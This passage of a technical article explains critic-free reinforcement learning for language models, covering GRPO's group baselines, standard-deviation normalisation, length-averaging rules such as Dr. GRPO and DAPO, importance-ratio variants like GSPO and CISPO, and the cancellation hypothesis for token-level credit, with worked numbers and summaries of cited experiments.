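$$R_i - \bar R = R_i - \frac{R_i}{K} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j = \frac{K-1}{K}\,A_i^{\text{LOO}} .$$

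With eight answers, every advantage is 12.5% smaller than RLOO's (for example, 0.75 instead of 0.857). If all groups are the same size, every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation changes the objective itself. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the expected gradient without division is $\nabla p$, up to the scale factor above. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it gives

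$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

GRPO in this form therefore maximises the average of an arcsine function of the success rate instead of the average success rate. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, credit Davis and Recht with proving this.

The arcsine objective is steepest near success rates of 0 and 100%. Raising a prompt's success rate from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, adds about 0.64 to the objective, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20. If an update raised one prompt from 0 to 10% and lowered another from 50% to 35%, the arcsine objective would rise even though the average success rate fell.

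The division also changes how large the advantages are:

| Success rate | Average size of advantage, undivided | Average size, divided | Multiplier on $\nabla p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10.1 |

Prompts of middling difficulty have the largest average advantages with or without dividing by the standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues write that normalisation gives these prompts more weight, but the division narrows the gap between a prompt with a 50% success rate and one with a 1% success rate, from about 25 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

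These figures assume large groups. In a small group, a single success among failures can't produce a very large advantage, and the multiplier on $\nabla p$ never exceeds $\sqrt{K-1}$. With eight answers, that limit is 2.6, compared with a multiplier of about 1.9 for a prompt with a 50% success rate, so very hard and very easy prompts can get only modestly more weight. With 64 answers, the limit is 7.9 and the multiplier at 50% is 2.0, so the difference can be much larger.

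### Groups that all pass or all fail

Under both RLOO and GRPO, a group whose answers all get the same reward has no effect on the policy, apart from any KL penalty, because every advantage is zero. This happens with probability $p^K + (1-p)^K$:

| Success rate | Uniform groups, $K = 8$ | Uniform groups, $K = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Practically none |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 53% |

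Computation spent on groups whose answers are all right or all wrong is wasted, and the waste on easy prompts grows as the model improves. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO for maths training and requires the number of right answers to be more than zero and less than the group size. The filter keeps uninformative groups out of the update, but the model still has to generate them. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, it needs about 13 groups of eight, or roughly 100 answers, to produce one usable group on average.

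A critic can still provide a training signal when every sampled answer fails. If it predicts a 25% chance of success and all eight answers fail, each one starts with an advantage of −0.25. Its predictions later in each answer can also distinguish an answer that went wrong immediately from one that was promising until the last step.

### How good a substitute the group mean is

Zhou and colleagues analyse the group baseline as a U-statistic, an average of one symmetric function over every pair in a sample. Their main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation and uses the leave-one-out mean. The gradient estimate for a prompt can then be written as

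$$\hat g = \binom{K}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{2}\,(R_i - R_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big).$$

A pair of answers with the same reward contributes nothing. A pair with one right and one wrong answer pushes the policy toward the right one and away from the wrong one. In the example with eight answers, 12 of the 28 pairs are mixed in this way. An even split would give 16 mixed pairs, a single right answer would give 7, and a group that is all right or all wrong would give none.

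A standard result about U-statistics splits this estimate into the true gradient and two uncorrelated errors. One is exactly the error of an oracle, an imaginary algorithm that uses the true success rate $V(x)$ as its baseline. The other comes from having to estimate that rate from the remaining answers. The mean squared error is therefore

$$\frac{\text{oracle's error for one answer}}{K} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{K^2}\right),$$

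so the cost of not knowing the true value shrinks faster than the noise that the oracle also has. If the squared size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward and sampling noise dominates, the extra error is about $1/(K-1)$ of the oracle's, which is 14% for eight answers and under 2% for 64.

To check this, the team measured gradient errors on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions, using a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. With eight answers per question, the group baseline's error was already close to the oracle's, and with 32 or 64 the two errors were nearly indistinguishable. Using no baseline gave the largest error in every setting.

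Zhou and colleagues also prove that no other baseline that depends only on the prompt can do better once groups are large. The proof assumes that the squared size of the gradient is uncorrelated with the reward. They defend this assumption by citing the success of PPO and similar methods. But it could easily fail for text, because longer answers tend to have larger gradients and may be right more or less often than short ones.

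The oracle in this theorem gives only the value of the prompt. A perfect PPO critic would give the value of every prefix, and could remove noise that no prompt-level baseline can remove. The theorem shows that sampling replaces the critic's first prediction almost perfectly, but leaves open whether the later predictions were useful.

An appendix extends the analysis to GRPO with division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The gradient estimate then approaches a U-statistic as the group grows, provided that the standard deviation is bounded away from zero. This condition excludes prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, where the division matters most.

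### How large a group should be

Larger groups don't have to mean more answers in total. With a budget of $N$ answers per step, a trainer can spread them over $B = N/K$ prompts, so larger groups mean fewer prompts. The analysis by Zhou and colleagues bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and the bound depends on

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BK} + \frac{c_3}{BK^2} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(c_1 K + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{K}\Big).$$

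The $c_1$ term reflects differences between prompts and is smaller with many small groups, while the $c_3$ term reflects errors in the baseline and is smaller with large groups. Their sum is smallest at $K^* = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$ for any budget. The best group size should therefore depend on the data and the model, but not on the length of training or the total number of sampled answers.

The experiments support this only weakly. On grade-school problems, with 1,024 answers per step, a group size of 32 gave the highest average accuracy at four of five checkpoints, but most of the differences were not statistically significant over five runs. On the harder MATH problems, a group size of 64 worked best with 1,024 and 2,048 answers per step, and 128 worked best with 4,096. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the limited supply of prompts caused this shift. However, each MATH result comes from a single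 run, and all 18 scores lie between 74.9% and 78.2%, so chance could explain the order. Practitioners may find it more useful that accuracy changed so little between groups of 4 and groups of 128.

### The objection from classical control

Outside language modelling, critics still seem to be worth training. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with PPO on five standard control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid walk. PPO with its critic clearly beat every critic-free version on every task except the pole. The critic-free versions, whose baselines included a moving average and a plain batch mean, performed about equally well, so GRPO's particular baseline made little difference.

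HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was the worst case. No critic-free method learned it at $\gamma = 1$, and GRPO did best with $\gamma$ around 0.9. de Oliveira and colleagues point out that it was the only task whose episodes can't end early. When a fall ends an episode, good and bad attempts get very different totals. HalfCheetah's attempts all run for 1,000 steps, and the total reward mixes the effects of every action.

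Part of PPO's lead may come from how often it updated. PPO updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, using the critic to estimate the rewards still to come, whereas GRPO updated only after complete episodes. In a million steps on HalfCheetah, PPO gets about 980 rounds of training and GRPO gets 125. Being able to update before an episode ends is a benefit of having a critic, separate from assigning credit more accurately.

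The episodes in each group were also poorly matched. Control tasks have no prompts, so the team grouped episodes from parallel simulations with different random starting states. A high score could therefore mean a better policy or just an easier start. Groups of eight mostly outperformed larger ones, which the team attributes to mixing unrelated episodes.

Language-model training avoids this last problem because every answer in a group starts from the same prompt. Copying a prompt is trivial, and Zhou and colleagues consider sampling more answers drastically more efficient than training a critic. Having a single reward at the end also helps. The control tasks mostly give rewards along the way, and GRPO weights every action by the episode's total reward, so rewards earned before an action add noise. A text rewarded only at the end has no earlier rewards.

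A strong starting policy matters because a group baseline can only work if some answers succeed. A randomly initialised model would fail nearly every maths problem, so nearly all its groups would contain only failed answers. Deterministic transitions remove only some of the noise, because the model's own sampling still adds noise at every token. The objection from control therefore still largely applies to very long answers and to models whose tools return unpredictable results.

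Using groups also introduces delay, because the trainer can't compute a group's advantages until its slowest answer is finished, and one answer may be many times longer than the rest. If generation and training run in parallel, the policy has often changed by the time the group is complete. With a critic, the trainer can compute an answer's advantages as soon as that answer is finished.

Direct comparisons on language models give mixed results. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, using an ordinary critic at $\lambda = 1$. The critic beat the mean of a group of eight answers per prompt on a mixture of generated reasoning puzzles, but did slightly worse than the mean of four answers on predicting program inputs and outputs. These results are averages over two and three runs, respectively. In a comparison by Yuan and colleagues, a carefully prepared critic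 beat GRPO by ten points on AIME, which suggests that the critic's advantage depends heavily on its preparation.

### Who trains without a critic

DeepSeek described using GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* and again for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the method widely known. Zhou and colleagues also name Alibaba's Qwen2.5 among the open models that helped establish it. Some companies are still interested in critics. The ByteDance teams behind VC-PPO and *VAPO* kept the critic, and the 2026 work by Venkatraman and colleagues on critics comes partly from Mistral AI.

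In a June 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues find that critic-free policy gradients dominate current practice, and that nearly all methods learn from complete returns instead of a critic's predictions. They add that some researchers still see benefits in critics for long tasks. The survey covers published work, so it is a poor guide to the methods that developers keep private.

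## Weighting, clipping and averaging: by token or by whole answer

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, but the software still computes a loss for each token and combines these losses into one number. How it combines them determines how much a long answer counts relative to a short one. Most of the answers used in training were written by a slightly older version of the model. The software corrects for this with the ratio of the current model's probability to the older one's, which it can compute for each token or for the whole answer.

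### Three ways to average

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss for token $t$ of answer $i$, $|y_i|$ the answer's length and $B$ the number of answers. Lambert compares three rules:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}, \qquad \frac{\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i |y_i|}, \qquad \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_{\max}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}.$$

The original GRPO divides by each answer's length. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", divides by a constant $L_{\max}$, usually the limit on answer length.

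Take two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of −1. If they made up the whole batch and $L_{\max}$ were 1,000, the weights would be:

| Divisor | Each token, short answer | Each token, long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | −0.005 | −0.0005 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All tokens (DAPO) | −0.0009 | −0.0009 | −0.09 | −0.91 |
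| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

GRPO spreads the same total penalty over ten times as many tokens in the long answer. If both answers contain the same 20-token mistake, training discourages it ten times as strongly in the short one. The other two rules penalise the mistake equally in both answers. Their weights differ only in overall size, which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

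The policy gradient favours the constant. The gradient of the average final reward contains a plain sum over tokens. Dividing that sum by a constant changes only the step size, but dividing by the answer's own length changes what the model learns to maximise. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and holding the baseline $b$ fixed, the expected first update on fresh samples is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\Big].$$

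With a baseline of 0.25, dividing by length makes a wrong answer effectively worth −0.0025 per token at 100 tokens and −0.00025 at 1,000. A right answer is worth 0.0075 and 0.00075 per token at the same lengths. The division therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are right.

### Does the division make answers longer?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO to remove it. They argue that GRPO's length division may partly explain why answers grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Many researchers had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

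The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was trained on MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At first, answers got longer under both methods as the reward rose. Once the reward levelled off, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On five maths test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and it was about as accurate. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on maths showed the same pattern.

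The result for wrong answers fits the formula best. The formula alone does not predict that answers will get longer overall, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all the answers in a group had the same length, the pressure to lengthen the wrong ones would equal the pressure to shorten the right ones. Overall growth requires some further difference, such as wrong answers that vary more in length. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so these runs don't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

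*RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some separate evidence. It compares two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method and finds that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers only.

The problem also occurs outside GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, and found that all five do. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence fills the same fixed context, so dividing by its length is dividing by a constant.

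*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives two reasons for averaging over all tokens. Under GRPO's rule, the model learns too little from good long solutions, and very long answers full of gibberish and repetition are penalised too weakly. The team trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with 16 answers per prompt and added its changes to GRPO one at a time. Token averaging raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41% to 42%, but the team kept it because training became more stable and answer length grew in what they considered a healthier way.

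DAPO's divisor varies, and its effect depends on which tokens the software counts. The published formula divides by the total number of tokens in one prompt's group of answers. If one prompt's answers average 500 tokens and another's average 5,000, each token in the second group gets a tenth of the weight. Long wrong answers are no longer penalised less per token than short wrong answers to the same prompt, but tokens still get less weight when the prompt needs long answers. The total over a large batch varies much less, so dividing by it is close to Dr. GRPO's rule. Lambert warns that adding up gradients from several small batches before each update can change the balance again.

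It is unclear how much these choices affect accuracy. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear performance gain from Dr. GRPO over GRPO for models that search for information, and leaves the reason open. *λ-GRPO* (2025) criticises both DAPO's and Dr. GRPO's rules as heuristic and proposes learning the token weights instead. The criticism is fair for DAPO's rule, but Dr. GRPO's constant follows from the objective. The case for using that constant is strongest when the length of wrong answers matters, either because longer answers cost more to generate or because length is being read as a sign of reasoning.

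### Correcting for an older model

After the first update on a batch, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to answers that the current model is more likely to write than the old one was. For a whole answer, the exact weight is the product of PPO's ratios $\rho_t$, each token's current probability divided by its old one:

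$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t.$$

This weight is right on average but very noisy for long answers. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 2. An answer whose sum is one standard deviation above the median then gets about seven times the median weight, so a few answers would dominate each update.

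PPO and GRPO weight each token's gradient by its own ratio $\rho_t$ and leave out the ratios of the other tokens. The ratios before token $t$ would correct for how often the current model reaches that point in the text, and the ratios after it would correct for how the current model would continue. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes the token ratio as correcting only the next-token distribution, given a history that the old model sampled. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the uncorrected difference in histories a state distribution gap, and lists DAPO among several later methods that still use token ratios.

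The omission is easier to justify when the two models are close. If every ratio is near one, then

$$\prod_{t}\rho_t \approx 1 + \sum_t(\rho_t - 1).$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by the answer's advantage gives $\hat A\sum_t\rho_t$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the current model. The first term is GRPO's objective before clipping and division by length. So although the reward is for the whole answer, token ratios approximate the exact whole-answer correction to first order. At the first update, when all the ratios are one, the token-ratio and whole-answer objectives have the same gradient.

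The approximation gets worse with length. If every token in a 100-token answer has a ratio of 1.001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With 1,000 such tokens, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. In practice some ratios are above one and others below, so they partly cancel, but the two models still have to be closer together for the approximation to stay accurate on long answers.

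### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group, reject token ratios altogether in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. They report that GRPO runs on very large models can collapse irreversibly, and that going back to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the clipping ranges didn't help. They blame the collapse on noise from the token ratios, which accumulates over long answers and which clipping makes worse.

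One of their arguments is that importance sampling needs many samples, while GRPO has only one token from each next-token distribution. This is weak, because an importance weight is right on average even for a single sample, and the noise can average out over the rest of the batch. They also argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Since the verifier scores whole answers, they give each answer a single ratio:

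$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO puts it in PPO's clipped objective, with GRPO's group advantage, so clipping keeps or drops an entire answer at once. Before clipping, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i\,\hat A_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

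where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Every token in an answer has the same weight.

The argument that the weight should match the unit of reward supports using the exact probability ratio for the whole answer, but GSPO uses a root of that ratio. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the answer has become 2.72 times as likely, but $s_i$ is only 1.001. Zheng and colleagues take the root because a few tokens could otherwise make the ratio fluctuate widely, and because answers of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. GSPO is therefore a practical compromise, as token ratios are, rather than a more exact form of importance sampling.

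The gradient also divides by each answer's length, which brings back the bias that Liu and colleagues removed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) supports whole-answer ratios but addresses this length bias.

### What the GSPO experiments support

Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, splitting each batch into four parts. With the same amount of computation, GSPO achieved higher training accuracy than GRPO and better test results on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, and its training stayed stable. They also used GSPO for the released Qwen3 models.

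The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. After a single update, about 10% of the experts used for a given answer changed, which made token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO converged normally only when the team stored the old model's choice of experts and reused it to compute the ratios, which takes extra memory and communication between machines. GSPO didn't need this step, because an answer's average ratio is less sensitive to jumps at individual tokens. This is a strong practical argument for GSPO on mixture-of-experts models. Ordinary dense networks use all their parameters for every token, so they don't have this source of fluctuation.

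GRPO's clipping limits were 0.2 below one and 0.27 above, while GSPO's were 0.0003 and 0.0004. GSPO's limits apply to an average over the answer's tokens, so the total probability of a long answer can still change a lot. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens drops out of the update once its total probability has risen by 49%, and one of 10,000 tokens once it has risen 55-fold.

GSPO's clipping excluded about a hundred times as many tokens from updates as GRPO's did, yet GSPO learned faster. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. But the whole-answer clipping itself may explain the faster learning. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this clipping on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model of the same size and found that the training curves mostly overlapped with or without the weight $s_i$ in the update.

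This is unsurprising given the clipping range that Zheng and colleagues chose. An answer with $s_i$ between 0.9997 and 1.0004 has a weight very close to one, so removing the weight changes almost nothing. The experiment, which the paper presents as preliminary, suggests that GSPO is stable because of which answers it drops, not because it weights the others more accurately.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) credits GSPO with more stable updates but warns that its tight clipping, which drops whole answers, can slow learning. The paper also objects that a single ratio hides differences between tokens. This matters less than it seems for assigning credit, because a token ratio measures how far the token's probability has moved, not whether the token helped. Zheng and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, for cases where a trainer has separate token advantages.

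### CISPO: clip the weight, keep the token

PPO's usual 20% limit on changes to a token's probability is tightest for rare tokens. In a right answer, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the update once it passes 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the limit, because a 20% increase would take it to 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1. In the *DAPO* experiments, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* raised that limit from 20% to 28%, which increased the AIME score from 36% to 38%.

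The Chinese developer MiniMax found in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that clipping removed certain tokens after the first update, so they could not contribute to later updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, gives "Wait" and "Recheck" as examples. These words are rare but can lead a model to correct a failing solution.

MiniMax's method, clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), limits the weight instead of removing the token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the objective for a group as

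$$\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(\hat\rho_{i,t})\,\hat A_{i,t}\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}), \qquad \hat\rho_{i,t} = \min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}).$$

Here sg ("stop gradient") means the software treats the weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The upper limit prevents very large updates. There is no effective lower limit, so tokens that the current model would rarely choose can have a weight close to zero. The objective averages over all tokens, as DAPO's does.

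To compare the methods, take a right answer of 1,000 tokens whose geometric mean ratio is 1.0002. One of its tokens has become 50% more likely and another hasn't changed. With an upper limit of 1.2 for GRPO and 1.28 for CISPO, the weights before multiplying by the advantage and averaging are:

| Method | Token with ratio 1.5 | Token with ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact whole-answer ratio | 1.22 | 1.22 |
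| PPO and GRPO | 0 | 1 |
| GSPO | 1.0002 | 1.0002 |
| CISPO | 1.28 | 1 |

CISPO continues to make the first token more likely, while PPO and GRPO stop doing so until the next batch. The drawback is that CISPO never stops a token's own update. MiniMax describes the resulting update as stable and kept the method for its M2 models, which suggests the drawback is manageable in practice. Lambert notes that GSPO and CISPO come from companies training large mixture-of-experts models, and that researchers have studied them less in smaller experiments, where they may also help less.

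### Is the ratio's unit the problem?

If token ratios were the root of the instability, changing only the clipping rule should not cure it. Qi and colleagues tested such a change while developing their critic-based method. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, with four updates per batch. With PPO's usual clipping, the reward rose and then collapsed. They then switched to divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which keeps the token ratios but clips according to the absolute change in probability:

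$$|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)| \le \epsilon .$$

A rare token and a common token can now move by the same amount. Training stayed stable with $\lambda = 1$, but at 0.99 it became unstable again until the team improved the critic. This was a small test on a dense model, so it doesn't explain the collapses Zheng and colleagues saw. But it shows that the stability of training with token ratios can depend on the clipping rule.

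Other methods restore some of the correction that token ratios leave out. *Regularized Score Centering* includes a comparison method that applies the exact whole-answer ratio but rejects some answers entirely. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) replaces the product of the earlier ratios with the smallest of them, which avoids the exploding product. However, a single token that has become much less likely can then weaken the update for everything after it, including sound reasoning. The method also shrinks the updates considerably. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average weight was 0.25 in the first tenth of an answer and 0.20 in the last, compared with about 1 throughout for CISPO.

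## What one score for a whole answer does to individual tokens

With a shared advantage, every token's gradient is multiplied by the same number, whether the token is in a key step of a proof or is just a comma. This gives the right gradient on average, but the gradient from any single answer is mostly noise, and the noise grows with the answer's length. Models learn anyway, and researchers disagree about why. Some argue that training on many answers at once turns the shared score into finer-grained credit, while others see a basic failure of credit assignment.

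### Right on average

Suppose a model starts a problem with one of two plans, each half the time. The good plan leads to a right answer 80% of the time and the bad plan 20% of the time, so the overall success rate is 50%. The good plan's true advantage is $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$, but no single answer ever shows that number. With a baseline of 0.5, an answer that follows the good plan gets +0.5 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. The average is

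$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = +0.3 .$$

One in five answers that use the good plan therefore pushes the model away from it. The single-answer estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is larger than the advantage. Averaging over 16 such answers reduces the standard error to 0.1.

Suppose the model follows its plan with either "So" or "Thus", and the choice makes no difference to the result, so the true advantage of both words is zero. After the good plan, however, each word gets an average weight of +0.3, because most of these answers succeed. This weight is a biased estimate of the word's advantage, but the gradient is still unbiased. Raising the probability of "So" lowers that of "Thus", and vice versa, and by the baseline identity these effects cancel exactly on average. In any one answer, though, the word the model happened to write still becomes more or less likely, even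 though it didn't affect the result.

An exact critic would predict 0.8 after the good plan, so the filler word would get +0.2 or −0.8. These values average zero and have a mean square of 0.16 instead of 0.25. The difference of 0.09 is the squared gap between the two baselines, as it was for baselines at the prompt. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the size of a token's gradient is unrelated to the reward, the same rule holds at every point in an answer, with the squared gap scaled by the average squared size of that gradient.

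Jiang and colleagues warn that in extreme cases a fixed baseline can be worse than none. This can happen at particular points in an answer. If a mistake has cut the chance of success to 0.1, a baseline of 0.5 adds 0.16 to the mean square, while a baseline of zero adds only 0.01. But the values of all the points the model might reach after a given number of tokens average to the prompt's value, so across those points the prompt's value is a better baseline than zero, unless gradient size and value are related.

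### How the noise grows with length

Long answers make the problem worse in a predictable way. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, start from the sum of an answer's token gradients, all multiplied by one final reward. Given the text before it, each token's log-probability gradient averages zero. Gradients at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and their squared sizes add up:

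$$\mathbb{E}\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big\lVert\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big\rVert^2 .$$

This is a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

If only the choice of plan affects the reward, the useful part of the gradient is the same for a 10,000-token answer as for a 100-token one. The noise has about a hundred times the variance in the longer answer, so it takes about a hundred times as many answers to get the same precision. The difference is usually smaller in practice, because longer answers tend to contain more choices that matter.

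Tokens that the model is almost sure of also add little noise. Li and colleagues approximate a token's share by the gradient with respect to the model's output scores, which has the squared size

$$1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)^2 .$$

This averages 0.5 over what the model might write when two words are equally likely, and about 0.02 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. The noise therefore depends mostly on how many uncertain tokens an answer contains.

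Li and colleagues blame this noise for a common kind of training collapse, in which a model improves for hundreds of steps before its gradients surge and its scores drop. They propose a baseline that changes over the course of the answer and gives more weight to samples with larger accumulated gradients. They report that groups of four answers then performed as well as groups of 32, and that total token use fell by more than 65%.

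The new baseline does not change the objective, apart from a small bias from estimating the baseline within the group, but it improves efficiency. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average, and efficient if it gets close to the true value with few samples. A shared advantage can be unbiased and still need far more samples than is practical to collect.

### Tokens that move against their answer's score

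Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that the likelihood of right answers may rise only slightly during GRPO training, or even fall. The usual account, that GRPO makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, is therefore not reliably true even of whole answers.

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability of every token in a batch before and after one GRPO update. For nearly half the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the sign of the answer's advantage. The share of tokens that became more likely was very similar in right and wrong answers, and the changes were of similar size. When the team trained on right answers alone, the pattern largely disappeared, which suggests that it comes from combining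 right and wrong answers in one update.

The explanation starts from the fact that all positions share the model's parameters, so training on one token also moves others. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability and $A_j$ the advantage of its answer. For a small update of size $\eta$ on $N$ tokens,

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k \ne j} A_k\, \langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big).$$

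The first term is the effect of the token's own advantage. The sum, called the coupling term, is the combined effect of all the other tokens in the batch.

To find which tokens affect each other, Cheng and colleagues approximate each token's gradient by its gradient in the model's last layer. The inner product of two tokens' gradients is then the product of two factors, one comparing the model's internal representations at the two positions and the other comparing its predictions. For two occurrences of the same token, with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, the second factor is roughly $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$, which is 0.64 if both probabilities are 0.2 and 0.0025 if both are 0.95. For different tokens it is usually close to zero. Coupling should therefore occur mainly between occurrences of the same token that the model was unsure about.

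For example, suppose a group has four right answers, each with an advantage of +1, and four wrong ones, each with −1. The word "first" appears once in each answer, while "check" appears once in three right answers and one wrong one. If an update to one copy of a word changes the probability of every other copy by the same amount, the updates to "first" add up to zero, and those to "check" add up to $3 - 1 = +2$. "Check" becomes more likely even in the wrong answer, where its advantage is negative.

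The cancellation hypothesis is that gradient contributions from wording common to right and wrong answers cancel, while those from wording more typical of right answers survive, so a score for the whole answer ends up as credit for particular tokens. Zhou and colleagues derived a pairwise formula for group baselines that already implies part of this, because it contains only differences between the gradients of two answers. But a single batch can only identify words that correlate with success, including some that do so by chance. Removing these chance correlations still takes many samples.

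### Testing the hypothesis

Cheng and colleagues tested the coupling term by leaving selected tokens out of the loss. They compared each candidate token's probability after this masked update with its probability after the normal one, and counted how often including the selected tokens raised it. Including random tokens raised the probability for 50.21% of candidates. Including copies of the candidate token that were predicted with low confidence raised it for 75.00%. Tokens that met only one of the two conditions, matching the candidate or having low confidence, gave rates of 66% and 43%.

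The coupling is evidently real, but the test used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, whose first step almost erases differences in gradient size. The last-layer approximation is also imperfect, since updating that layer alone moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as a full update did.

Another experiment asked whether the tokens that gained probability deserved it. For each sampled token, the model wrote 256 continuations from just after the token and 256 from just before it. The continuations from before the token already choose it with probability $p$, so the team corrected for this:

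$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\text{success rate after the token} - \text{success rate before it}}{1 - p} .$$

In both right and wrong answers, tokens that had become more likely had higher values on average than tokens that had become less likely. The gap widened with more prompts per batch and more answers per prompt.

The differences are small. In the batch-size experiment, Cheng and colleagues plot them in thousandths, whereas the standard error for a single token is about 0.04 when the success rate is near 50%. The differences therefore show up only in averages over many tokens. The ordinary theory also predicts them, since any update close to the true policy gradient should favour tokens with higher advantages.

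Changing the mix of right and wrong answers gives evidence more specific to cancellation. The value gap shrank, and sometimes became negative, when nearly all the answers in a group were right or nearly all were wrong. Training on right answers alone mostly boosted symbols, determiners and formatting. With wrong answers included, the gains shifted towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions. This fits the idea that the wrong answers cancel out the template all the answers share.

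### Keeping right and wrong answers together

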